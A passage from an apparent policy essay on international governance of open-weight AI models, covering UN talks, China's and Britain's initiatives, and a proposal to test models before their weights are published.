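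The Global Digital Compact gives the clearest support to open models, but the talks behind it largely left out how people could turn civilian AI into weapons. Boulanin and colleagues explain that military uses were outside the scope of the talks. Governments therefore endorsed the benefits of open models in one forum and discussed some of the dangers of AI in another.

Governments at the autonomous weapons talks in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing rules. They left open whether the rules would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Since 2019, the talks' guiding principles have mentioned the danger of terrorists acquiring such weapons, as UNIDIR notes. Even a strong treaty on weapons would probably not cover a general model that helps someone break into a hospital's network.

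China's 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan calls for cross-border open-source communities, and President Xi Jinping urged countries to encourage open source and sharing at the World AI Conference in July 2026. These statements do not oblige any Chinese company to publish a model. If the Commerce Ministry's draft becomes law, it will have much more effect on what companies may release.

Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate the Manchester Compact, which the Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. The compact's themes will need different treatment for open models. A developer cannot report incidents it never sees, so disclosure would also have to cover hosts and businesses that use the models. Independent checks could work well for open models, provided they took place before release.

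Özcan and colleagues would involve international oversight bodies in assessing models and setting safety thresholds. The Compact's negotiators could begin with a smaller step, in which governments require developers of the most capable models to have an altered version tested before publishing the weights and to give other governments a few weeks' notice of the results. China could add this condition to its simplified licences, and the United States could ask for it in its testing plan if it dropped the exemption for open models. Neither country would have to trust the other's promises about what happened to the weights afterwards, and hospitals and software maintainers elsewhere would have some time to prepare.
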